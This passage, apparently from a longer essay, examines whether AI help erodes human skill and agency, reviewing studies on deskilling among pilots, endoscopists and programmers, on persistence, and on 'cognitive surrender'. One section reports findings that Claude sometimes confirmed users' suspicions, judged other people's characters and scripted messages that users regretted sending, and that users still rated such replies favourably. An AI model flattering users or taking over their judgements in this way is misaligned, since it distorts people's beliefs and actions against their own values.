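Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed self-determination theory, hold that autonomy, competence and close relations with others are basic psychological needs, so people do badly without them whatever their culture or upbringing. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) tested this on about a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, students whose needs were better satisfied reported greater well-being, even if they said they did not much want those needs satisfied. The study relied on questionnaires, however, so the link may only reflect cheerful people describing their lives more favourably.

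Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, for reasons one endorses, and they distinguish it from independence. This distinction helps them explain an experiment that seems to contradict their view. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave children in San Francisco puzzles to solve. White American children worked hardest when they had picked the puzzles themselves, whereas Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had picked them. Deci and Ryan can say that a child who trusts her mother may accept her mother's choice willingly, and so be autonomous in their sense.

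That reply also applies to a man who gladly lets an assistant plan his days. He is acting willingly, so the theory cannot show that he needs to plan them without help. The theory also does not settle whether he governs his life by his own values, since he may endorse a plan that he no longer has the judgement to question.

The need for competence is closer to Russell's concern, because it is a need to be effective and to get better at things. But a person can meet it with a few skills and give up the rest. If Chen and her colleagues are right, people may also need something they hardly want, and a machine that acted only on people's wishes could miss that need.

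### What people say about AI

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, and workers rated only tasks they knew. For each task, they first considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated how much they would want an AI to do it for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

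The average answer was above 3, or "moderately", for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. It reached 4 for only about 7 per cent of tasks and fell to 2 or below for about 6 per cent. When workers answered 3 or more, their most common reason, given in 69 per cent of cases, was that automation would free their time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28).

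People in arts, design and media were the clearest exception. They favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks, and one of them wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues also asked how much a person should stay involved, on a five-point scale from not at all to essential. The most common preference, in 47 of the 104 occupations, was the middle point, an equal partnership. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

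This last figure may not show that workers want to stay involved, because the question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who thinks AI is unreliable will say that a lot is needed, even if he would love to be rid of the task. Many participants seem to have thought this way. In the interviews, 28 per cent expressed worry or dislike about using AI at work. Of that group, 45 per cent did not trust AI to be accurate or capable, while only 16.3 per cent (under 5 per cent of everyone interviewed) complained that it lacks human qualities, a category that includes the wish to keep creative control and make one's own decisions. Distrust of AI's accuracy or ability should fade as the systems improve, and they have improved a good deal since early 2025.

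*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 uses of AI agents, in and outside work, with each person judging nine. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and their professional work. Those who trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task wanted more automation, while those who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less. The link with fulfillment remained after the researchers controlled for the other factors, which makes it some of the better evidence that people want to do the activity itself and are not only worried about mistakes.

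Many of Wheeler's respondents said they were happy for an AI to do most of a task if they could supervise it or make the final decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workshops in which 54 knowledge workers likewise expected AI to do menial tasks under human review, though they worried about deskilling.

People say they mostly want AI to take over drudgery, but it may also take over work they enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations, and compared the ratings with an index of how far AI patents bear on each task. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact. The index measures what AI could plausibly do or speed up, so workers have not necessarily lost these tasks yet. But employers choosing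 what to automate have little reason to spare a task because someone likes doing it.

### What people hand over

Software developers were among the first people who could hand over most of their work, and they use AI heavily. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues surveyed developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 89.1 per cent said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit", and none said it didn't help at all. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

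In earlier research that Choudhuri and colleagues cite, developers most wanted AI to write tests and documentation. Fewer wanted it to write new code, a task that gave them a sense of accomplishment. One developer whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed in 2026 was pleased to spend time on "architecture and judgment instead of code". A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people gave up something they wanted to keep, or found they didn't miss it and came to take pride in other work. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge.

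Records of use are better evidence of behaviour than surveys are. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. The share later fell part of the way back. Such records do not show how users felt about the tasks they handed over. Someone who gives a chatbot an expenses claim, for example, may never have wanted to fill in the form themselves.

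Around the start of 2025, what people said they wanted AI to do and what they used it for were poor guides to each other. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude's use at that time. Many people who wanted help were not yet getting it, at least from that chatbot.

### A narrower premise

Russell's first step is easiest to defend as a claim about control. Many people want the final say, at work and elsewhere, and some will pay a little for it. Fewer want to carry out a task themselves, and those who do usually enjoy it or see it as part of who they are, as many artists do. People are also proud of what they have made, though a contribution as small as adding an egg to a cake mix may be enough for that.

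This evidence doesn't show whether people want to keep an ability they don't enjoy using. Nearly every study covered one task or one bet at a time, while Russell's claim is about whole futures. Someone might happily let a machine handle their tax return, travel plans and letters to the bank, and still be appalled at a life in which it did everything. Researchers could ask people directly about such a life, and whether they would accept some inconvenience now to avoid it. If they wouldn't, their preference would hardly justify a machine in refusing to help.

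The answers would probably differ from person to person, as the bets did. An AI that withheld help from everyone because people in general prefer not to be enfeebled would also withhold it from some people who don't have that preference.

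## How assistance weakens skill

Russell's argument also requires that help makes people less able, but often it doesn't. A woman who takes a taxi home does not forget how to drive, and a student who asks a teacher about a hard problem usually gets better at solving such problems. Help weakens a skill when it replaces the practice that would have built or maintained the skill. How far AI does this is an empirical question, and most of the experiments on it are very recent.

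### What goes missing

Suppose a sales manager writes a report every Friday in Spanish, her second language. She has to search her memory for words, and the effort of finding a word makes it easier to find the next time. She also gets practice putting sentences together, and when her colleagues point out her mistakes, she learns what she had wrong.

Then she starts asking an AI to write the report from her notes. She no longer produces any Spanish herself, so she makes no mistakes for anyone to correct. Her Spanish slowly gets worse, or stops improving if she was still learning. It seems to her as good as ever because she understands every word when she reads the report, and recognising a word is much easier than producing it.

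Meanwhile, her reports have improved. Her employer sees only the reports and cannot tell that her Spanish has declined, and she may not notice until a customer phones. Studies of how help affects a skill therefore have to measure unaided performance, which productivity studies usually don't do.

If she had instead written each report herself and then asked the AI to mark the mistakes, she would have had all the practice and more correction than her colleagues ever gave her. The effect of assistance on skill therefore depends a good deal on which part of the work the assistant does.

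### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators watched them, ready to step in. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable, so they automated whatever they could. They left the remaining tasks to the operators without much thought about whether the operators could still do them.

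An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few actions, and the output changes smoothly to the new level. When a novice does it, the output swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, beginning with the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching automatic controls may be a novice again. When he has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the plant needs unusual handling from someone better than average.

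Bainbridge thought an operator's knowledge of the plant would fade too. People quickly recall what they use often, and she contrasted this with a school subject they had passed an exam in and never thought about since. In her view, operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Most of the people who supervised the first automated plants had run such plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automation was "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, a plant could run well for years after it had stopped training new operators effectively, and its managers would find out only when the last of the old operators retired.

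Watching the machine does not make up for this. After about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the best automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on training.

She based this on other people's research and examples from industry. Her main concern was what happens when the machine fails, but her account of how people lose skills still applies on Russell's cruise ship, because an operator whose machine never fails gets even less practice.

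### An illustration in numbers

A simple rule makes the process easier to follow. It is only an illustration: nobody has fitted it to data, and the numbers are invented. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and let p be the share of the work that she does unaided. In each period, say a week, her skill changes like this:

new S = S + a·p·(1 − S) − d·(1 − p)·S

The term a·p·(1 − S) is what she gains from practice. It grows with the share of work she does herself and shrinks as she approaches mastery, because she has less left to learn. The term d·(1 − p)·S is what she loses through disuse, which is greater the more she hands over and the more skill she has to lose. Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, and solving for S at that point gives

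S = ap / (ap + d(1 − p))

If a is 0.10 and d is 0.05, the skill of someone who does half her work unaided settles at 0.67. If she then does only a fifth of it unaided, her skill falls towards 0.33. She loses only 0.02 in the first week, which she would hardly notice, and takes about eleven weeks to fall halfway to the new level. A beginner who starts with no skill and does a fifth of the work unaided climbs towards the same 0.33 and gets no further, so the rule covers both kinds of deskilling.

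The loss may also not show in the results. Suppose S is the share of her unaided work that she does well, and the machine does 95 per cent of its work well. When she did half the work, 81 per cent of the total was good. Once she does only a fifth and her skill has halved, 83 per cent is good, and her employer would see a small improvement.

Real skills differ from the rule in several ways. They fade at different speeds. If d were ten times smaller, the person doing a fifth of her work unaided would keep a skill of 0.83. The rule also counts all assisted work as useless for practice, but the manager who has an AI mark her Spanish is still practising. Under the rule, anyone can regain a lost skill by returning to unaided work. The rule also holds p fixed, although a person who gets worse at a task may well hand more of it to the AI.

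### Skills people already have

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for longer than people in most professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removing the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, a computer still showed the pilots where to steer. Casner's team then switched off that guidance too, so the pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. The researchers recorded how often pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

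Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display. To do this, pilots have to hold a picture of their position and route in their heads and keep updating it. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work", and that he and his colleagues saw the more worrying problems there.

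This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade. But pilots learn theirs very thoroughly and generally still fly the take-off by hand, which may be enough to maintain those skills. In the rule, d seems to be small for handling an aircraft and larger for working out where it is. AI assistants mostly take over recall, planning and reasoning, so if the same pattern holds, they affect the kind of skill that fades more easily.

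The study is limited evidence that the pilots lost skill, because they had not taken the same test years earlier, and navigating without a map may just be harder than holding a course. A simulator test of sixteen pilots also cannot show how quickly a pilot would recover with practice. Casner and colleagues thought that whether pilots kept their thinking skills might depend on how actively they stayed engaged while the automation flew. If so, a pilot who follows the flight closely gets some practice without touching the controls.

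Colonoscopy provides a more direct test, because hospitals routinely record how well doctors do it. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer later. Software can now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

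Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether doctors worked with it, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained when the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

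This was a before-and-after comparison, however, and other things had changed in the meantime. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres had been lucky in the few months before the software came. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

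With the software switched on in the same months, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less often than they had without it before, though that difference could be chance. Loss of skill alone makes this hard to explain, because if AI had only made the doctors worse at working alone, their results with it should not have fallen. The patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Budzyń and colleagues read the figure differently, as a sign that the trials that persuaded hospitals to buy such software may have overstated its benefit. Those trials usually compared examinations with AI to examinations without it in the same period. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, that comparison makes the software look more useful than it is.

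Even if AI did cause the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their examinations unaided, so they can hardly have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. More likely, they looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on such software may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A lapse of attention can come on quickly, but it may also pass quickly once the software is gone.

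*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' last figure was no better or worse than their first.

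So the trial does not confirm the Polish finding, but it tested something different. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using the software. If so, both results could be right, and doctors would risk missing adenomas mainly when they alternate between working with and without AI, or when the system goes down for a day.

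The trial could also have missed a real loss. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent, which would matter to patients. The researchers averaged over the whole last phase, so a decline that wore off after a few dozen examinations would hardly have shown. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden some loss.

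Pedersen and colleagues expected less experienced doctors to keep some of the improvement they made with AI, but found no clear sign that they did. The software helped them find more polyps but did not seem to teach them to find more on their own. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues was more encouraging. Unaided detection held up after AI was introduced, and the best doctors improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) argues that nobody has yet established how large or lasting the harm to skill is.

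### Skills people have yet to learn

Experienced doctors had worked unaided for decades before the software arrived. Someone who starts with an assistant has no such experience to fall back on, so Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies to her directly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this worry in an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers. The participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed every second while other parts of the program ran, and fetching records while handling any that were missing.

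Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, could also ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The chatbot group scored about 50 per cent on average, and the other group about 67 per cent. The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished the second task and four of the 26 participants without it did not.

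Mistakes probably explain much of the difference. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, against one with AI, and more of the errors made without AI came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, programmers would call a function without waiting for its result, and could not get the program to work until they understood what Trio was doing. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written.

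Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
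| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked questions to understand did about as well as those who had no AI. The two who scored highest worked almost the same way as the four who had the AI write everything, but they then asked about the code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to participants' scores, so spending longer on the task did not help unless they were thinking about it.

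These groups are tiny, and the people in them chose how to use the AI. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and do better in quizzes, so the table can't show that a person who copied their habits would learn as much. Only the overall comparison between people with and without AI used random assignment.

That comparison covers only about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks. The participants got a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, whereas someone who needed Trio for her job would have more reason to learn it. Most of them could presumably make up the difference in an afternoon with the manual. An hour-long experiment cannot test the more serious possibility that a programmer who works like this for years never learns to find faults in any code.

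GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer coding agents write, run and correct programs with much less involvement from the user, so the user encounters even fewer errors. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when working with these agents. But if agents reliably handle libraries like Trio, fewer programmers need to know them, and the lost learning matters less unless the same people have to supervise the agents.

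Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first trial run, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second, with explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. They eventually switched to another recruitment service and checked recordings of participants' screens.

### Giving up sooner

Regaining a skill takes some willingness to be slow and wrong for a while. If assistance weakened that willingness too, people would find it harder to recover any ability they had lost. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such an effect in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant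 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do unaided. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Liu and colleagues analysed data from 1,058 participants after excluding people who failed basic checks. The figures are for the last three questions, when nobody had AI.

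| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, but equally weak people stayed in the AI group because the assistant had given them the answers. In the second version, the researchers excluded people based on a test everyone took beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people perform worse immediately after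 using it is fairly consistent, but the evidence that it makes them give up is weaker than the paper's title implies, because it depends on the flawed first experiment and the smaller reading one.

In the improved version, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group got 65 per cent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI, and those who had ignored the assistant got 89 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which counts against the idea that weaker participants simply chose to ask for answers. But that test had only three easy problems and may not have separated people who were good at fractions from those who were only adequate. Researchers have found similar differences between people using AI tutors that give hints and people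 using tutors that give answers.

These experiments do not show people losing a skill they had, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Part of the gap may just be warm-up. By the final problems, people without AI had worked through about a dozen fractions themselves and had seen the right answer whenever they went wrong, while many of the others had been copying answers. Irritation may also explain some of the skipping. People who had just lost a helpful tool without explanation, and whose pay didn't depend on their answers, had little reason to struggle with a three-step fraction. The age of the model hardly matters here, because the assistant already had the answers and a newer model could not have done much better.

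Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might persist less. The first is that people get used to the assistant's speed. After a dozen answers that arrive in seconds, two minutes of arithmetic feels long, and asking the AI becomes more attractive the next time. The second is that people who never work through a problem on their own don't find out what they can do, so they give up on things they could have managed. Under either explanation, p in the rule above would change. A person who handed over some work would be inclined to hand over more, and her skill would fall further than the rule predicts. Liu and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also gave the final problems immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months of daily use. Retesting the same people the next day would at least show whether they had become less persistent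 or were only annoyed.

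## Handing over judgement as well as work

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother. She writes well and knows him better than anyone, but she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was in the wrong. It tells her firmly that he was. She asks what to do next, and sends him the cold message it drafts. A test of her unaided abilities would show no loss, because she could have judged the quarrel and written the message herself. But what she believed about her brother, how she judged him and what she did all came from the chatbot.

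She still had her skills, but she did not use her agency, because she left the decisions to the machine. She loses little by doing this once, but if she does it with every quarrel, purchase and job offer, a machine's decisions shape her life, even though she may still have every ability she started with. A person can also lose a skill and keep their agency, like a man who has forgotten how to read a map but still decides for himself where to go.

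### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loss in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are untrue to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations.

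Their example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or he might know the facts but, under the chatbot's influence, drift into putting economic needs first when he really cares more about the forest. Or he might be clear about the facts and his priorities but, short of time, have the chatbot draft his public comment, which then misstates his position. In this last case he could still have written the comment himself.

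The word "situationally" matters because prisoners and dying patients may have few options but can still see their circumstances clearly and act on their own values. The definition therefore does not depend on how many options or abilities a person has. Sharma and colleagues conclude that deskilling need not disempower anyone. On this view, people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS have lost a skill without losing power. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to perceive the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

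Sharma and colleagues' definition covers actions that others take on a person's behalf. If a machine on Russell's cruise ship told a passenger the truth, knew her values perfectly and ran her whole life to suit them, she would meet none of the definition's three conditions, even though she never decided anything. Sharma and colleagues might resist this conclusion, since they think that people have to discover their values for themselves. But autonomy includes actually making choices, so the passenger has lost some of it in a way their definition misses.

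### What people asked Claude to settle

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. AI models read them, to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user in each of the three ways. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript seldom reveals the user's values. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting something she did on Claude's advice.

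| What the user may lose | Most common pattern | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Claude agrees with what the user already suspects | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Her own value judgements | Claude passes verdicts on people's characters | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Her own actions | Claude writes complete scripts | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

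The most common severe form appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would still include 76,000 such cases.

The rate also varies widely by subject. Counting both moderate and severe cases, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential to disempower the user, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use, the rate was below 1 per cent. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly talks to a chatbot about her marriage.

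Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It supplied the exact wording, the emojis and timing instructions, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the texts with little or no change and came back for the next one. In one group of about 50 cases, users told Claude they had sent its messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

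These are the most convincing cases in the study, because the users recognised that the messages did not represent them. But regret also depends on the outcome. Someone whose scripted message wins back a partner will probably not regret sending it. If the message fails, she may disown words she would have written anyway. Many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

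The ratings are rough too. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, and this measure treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not tell whether a user who asked for a script in December was asking for one every day by March.

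### A rise, and a preference

Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

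The new models may have behaved differently, but the rise was gradual, which suggests that other causes contributed. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of users who rate conversations may also have changed. If Claude made fewer plain mistakes, fewer users would have submitted ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

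About 79.8 per cent of all ratings were thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of loss, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for that loss above this average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

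Timing may explain part of this preference. Overall approval rose from about 76 per cent in October 2024 to about 84 per cent a year later, while the potential to disempower was also rising, so the two could go together without one causing the other. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. But if people generally disliked having a chatbot settle things for them, the ratings should have shown it. Companies train chatbots partly on such approval. Approval in the moment followed by later regret is also consistent with present bias, although the study did not follow individual users from one to the other.

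Governments deciding how to respond to evidence like this face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report, whose advisory panel was nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on jobs, rather than as malicious use or malfunctions. This fits Russell's view that people could lose their autonomy to machines that work as intended.

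### Accepting answers without checking

Transcripts show what people asked for, but not whether they thought about the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

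In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without it.

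In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse, but were about as likely as the others to follow a wrong answer from the chatbot. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent for the rest, but still followed most of them despite the feedback. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

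The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved. The last two columns include puzzles on which they chose not to consult the chatbot.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. Across the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 per cent of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle,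 which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the rest, people rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were the mistakes that people tend to make by themselves, and some participants must have thought "10 cents" before they asked. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, and those with a misleading one got 68 per cent wrong. The chatbot caused some errors, but most would have happened without it.

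Participants also had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and many would have expected better from their ordinary experience of chatbots. Across good and bad advice combined, people in the first experiment solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles with the chatbot, compared with 46 per cent for others working alone. In the third experiment, people given the bonus and feedback did about equally well with and without the chatbot.

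Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored well on a reasoning test were less likely to. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot at most once. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the work for managers, repeats Shaw and Nave's claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles in one sitting cannot establish such a general claim.

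Fluent language may be one reason people trust these answers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people normally take fluent speech as evidence of a mind that understands, and may still do so even when they know they are talking to a computer. A chatbot's confident explanation, right or wrong, would then persuade them much as an expert's does.

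An AI can also influence what people say they think without answering a question. In a 2023 study that Sharma and colleagues cite, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and the opinions in their texts moved towards that side. Unlike the answer to a puzzle, which anyone can check afterwards, a shifted opinion may have nothing to be checked against.

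### Moral practice

The woman who quarrelled with her brother can still judge him fairly, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people could lose that ability too. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) applies to character an old debate about factories, where machines had made the practical knowledge of skilled machinists less valuable.

Following Aristotle, she argues that people become patient, fair or brave through practice rather than by learning a rule. They have to notice what a situation calls for, respond, see how it goes and do better next time, and they must do this many times before they can judge well in a new case. Moral skill is not enough for virtue, since a person may know how to comfort a friend and not bother, but good intentions are not much use without the skill. If a technology takes away the occasions for practice, people may therefore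 fail to develop good judgement, or lose it, even if the technology never makes a moral mistake.

Vallor's examples included automated weapons, which could take over soldiers' decisions about killing, and robots that look after the sick or old. A son who nurses his father learns when to help and when to leave him alone, partly by getting it wrong. If a robot does the nursing, the father may be just as comfortable, but the son does not learn this.

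This is Mill's claim about unused faculties, applied to the abilities people need to treat each other well. It also shows why losing agency cannot be neatly separated from losing skill. The woman begins by handing over judgements she could make herself. After years of doing so, she may no longer be able to make them, and then she has less reason to take them back.

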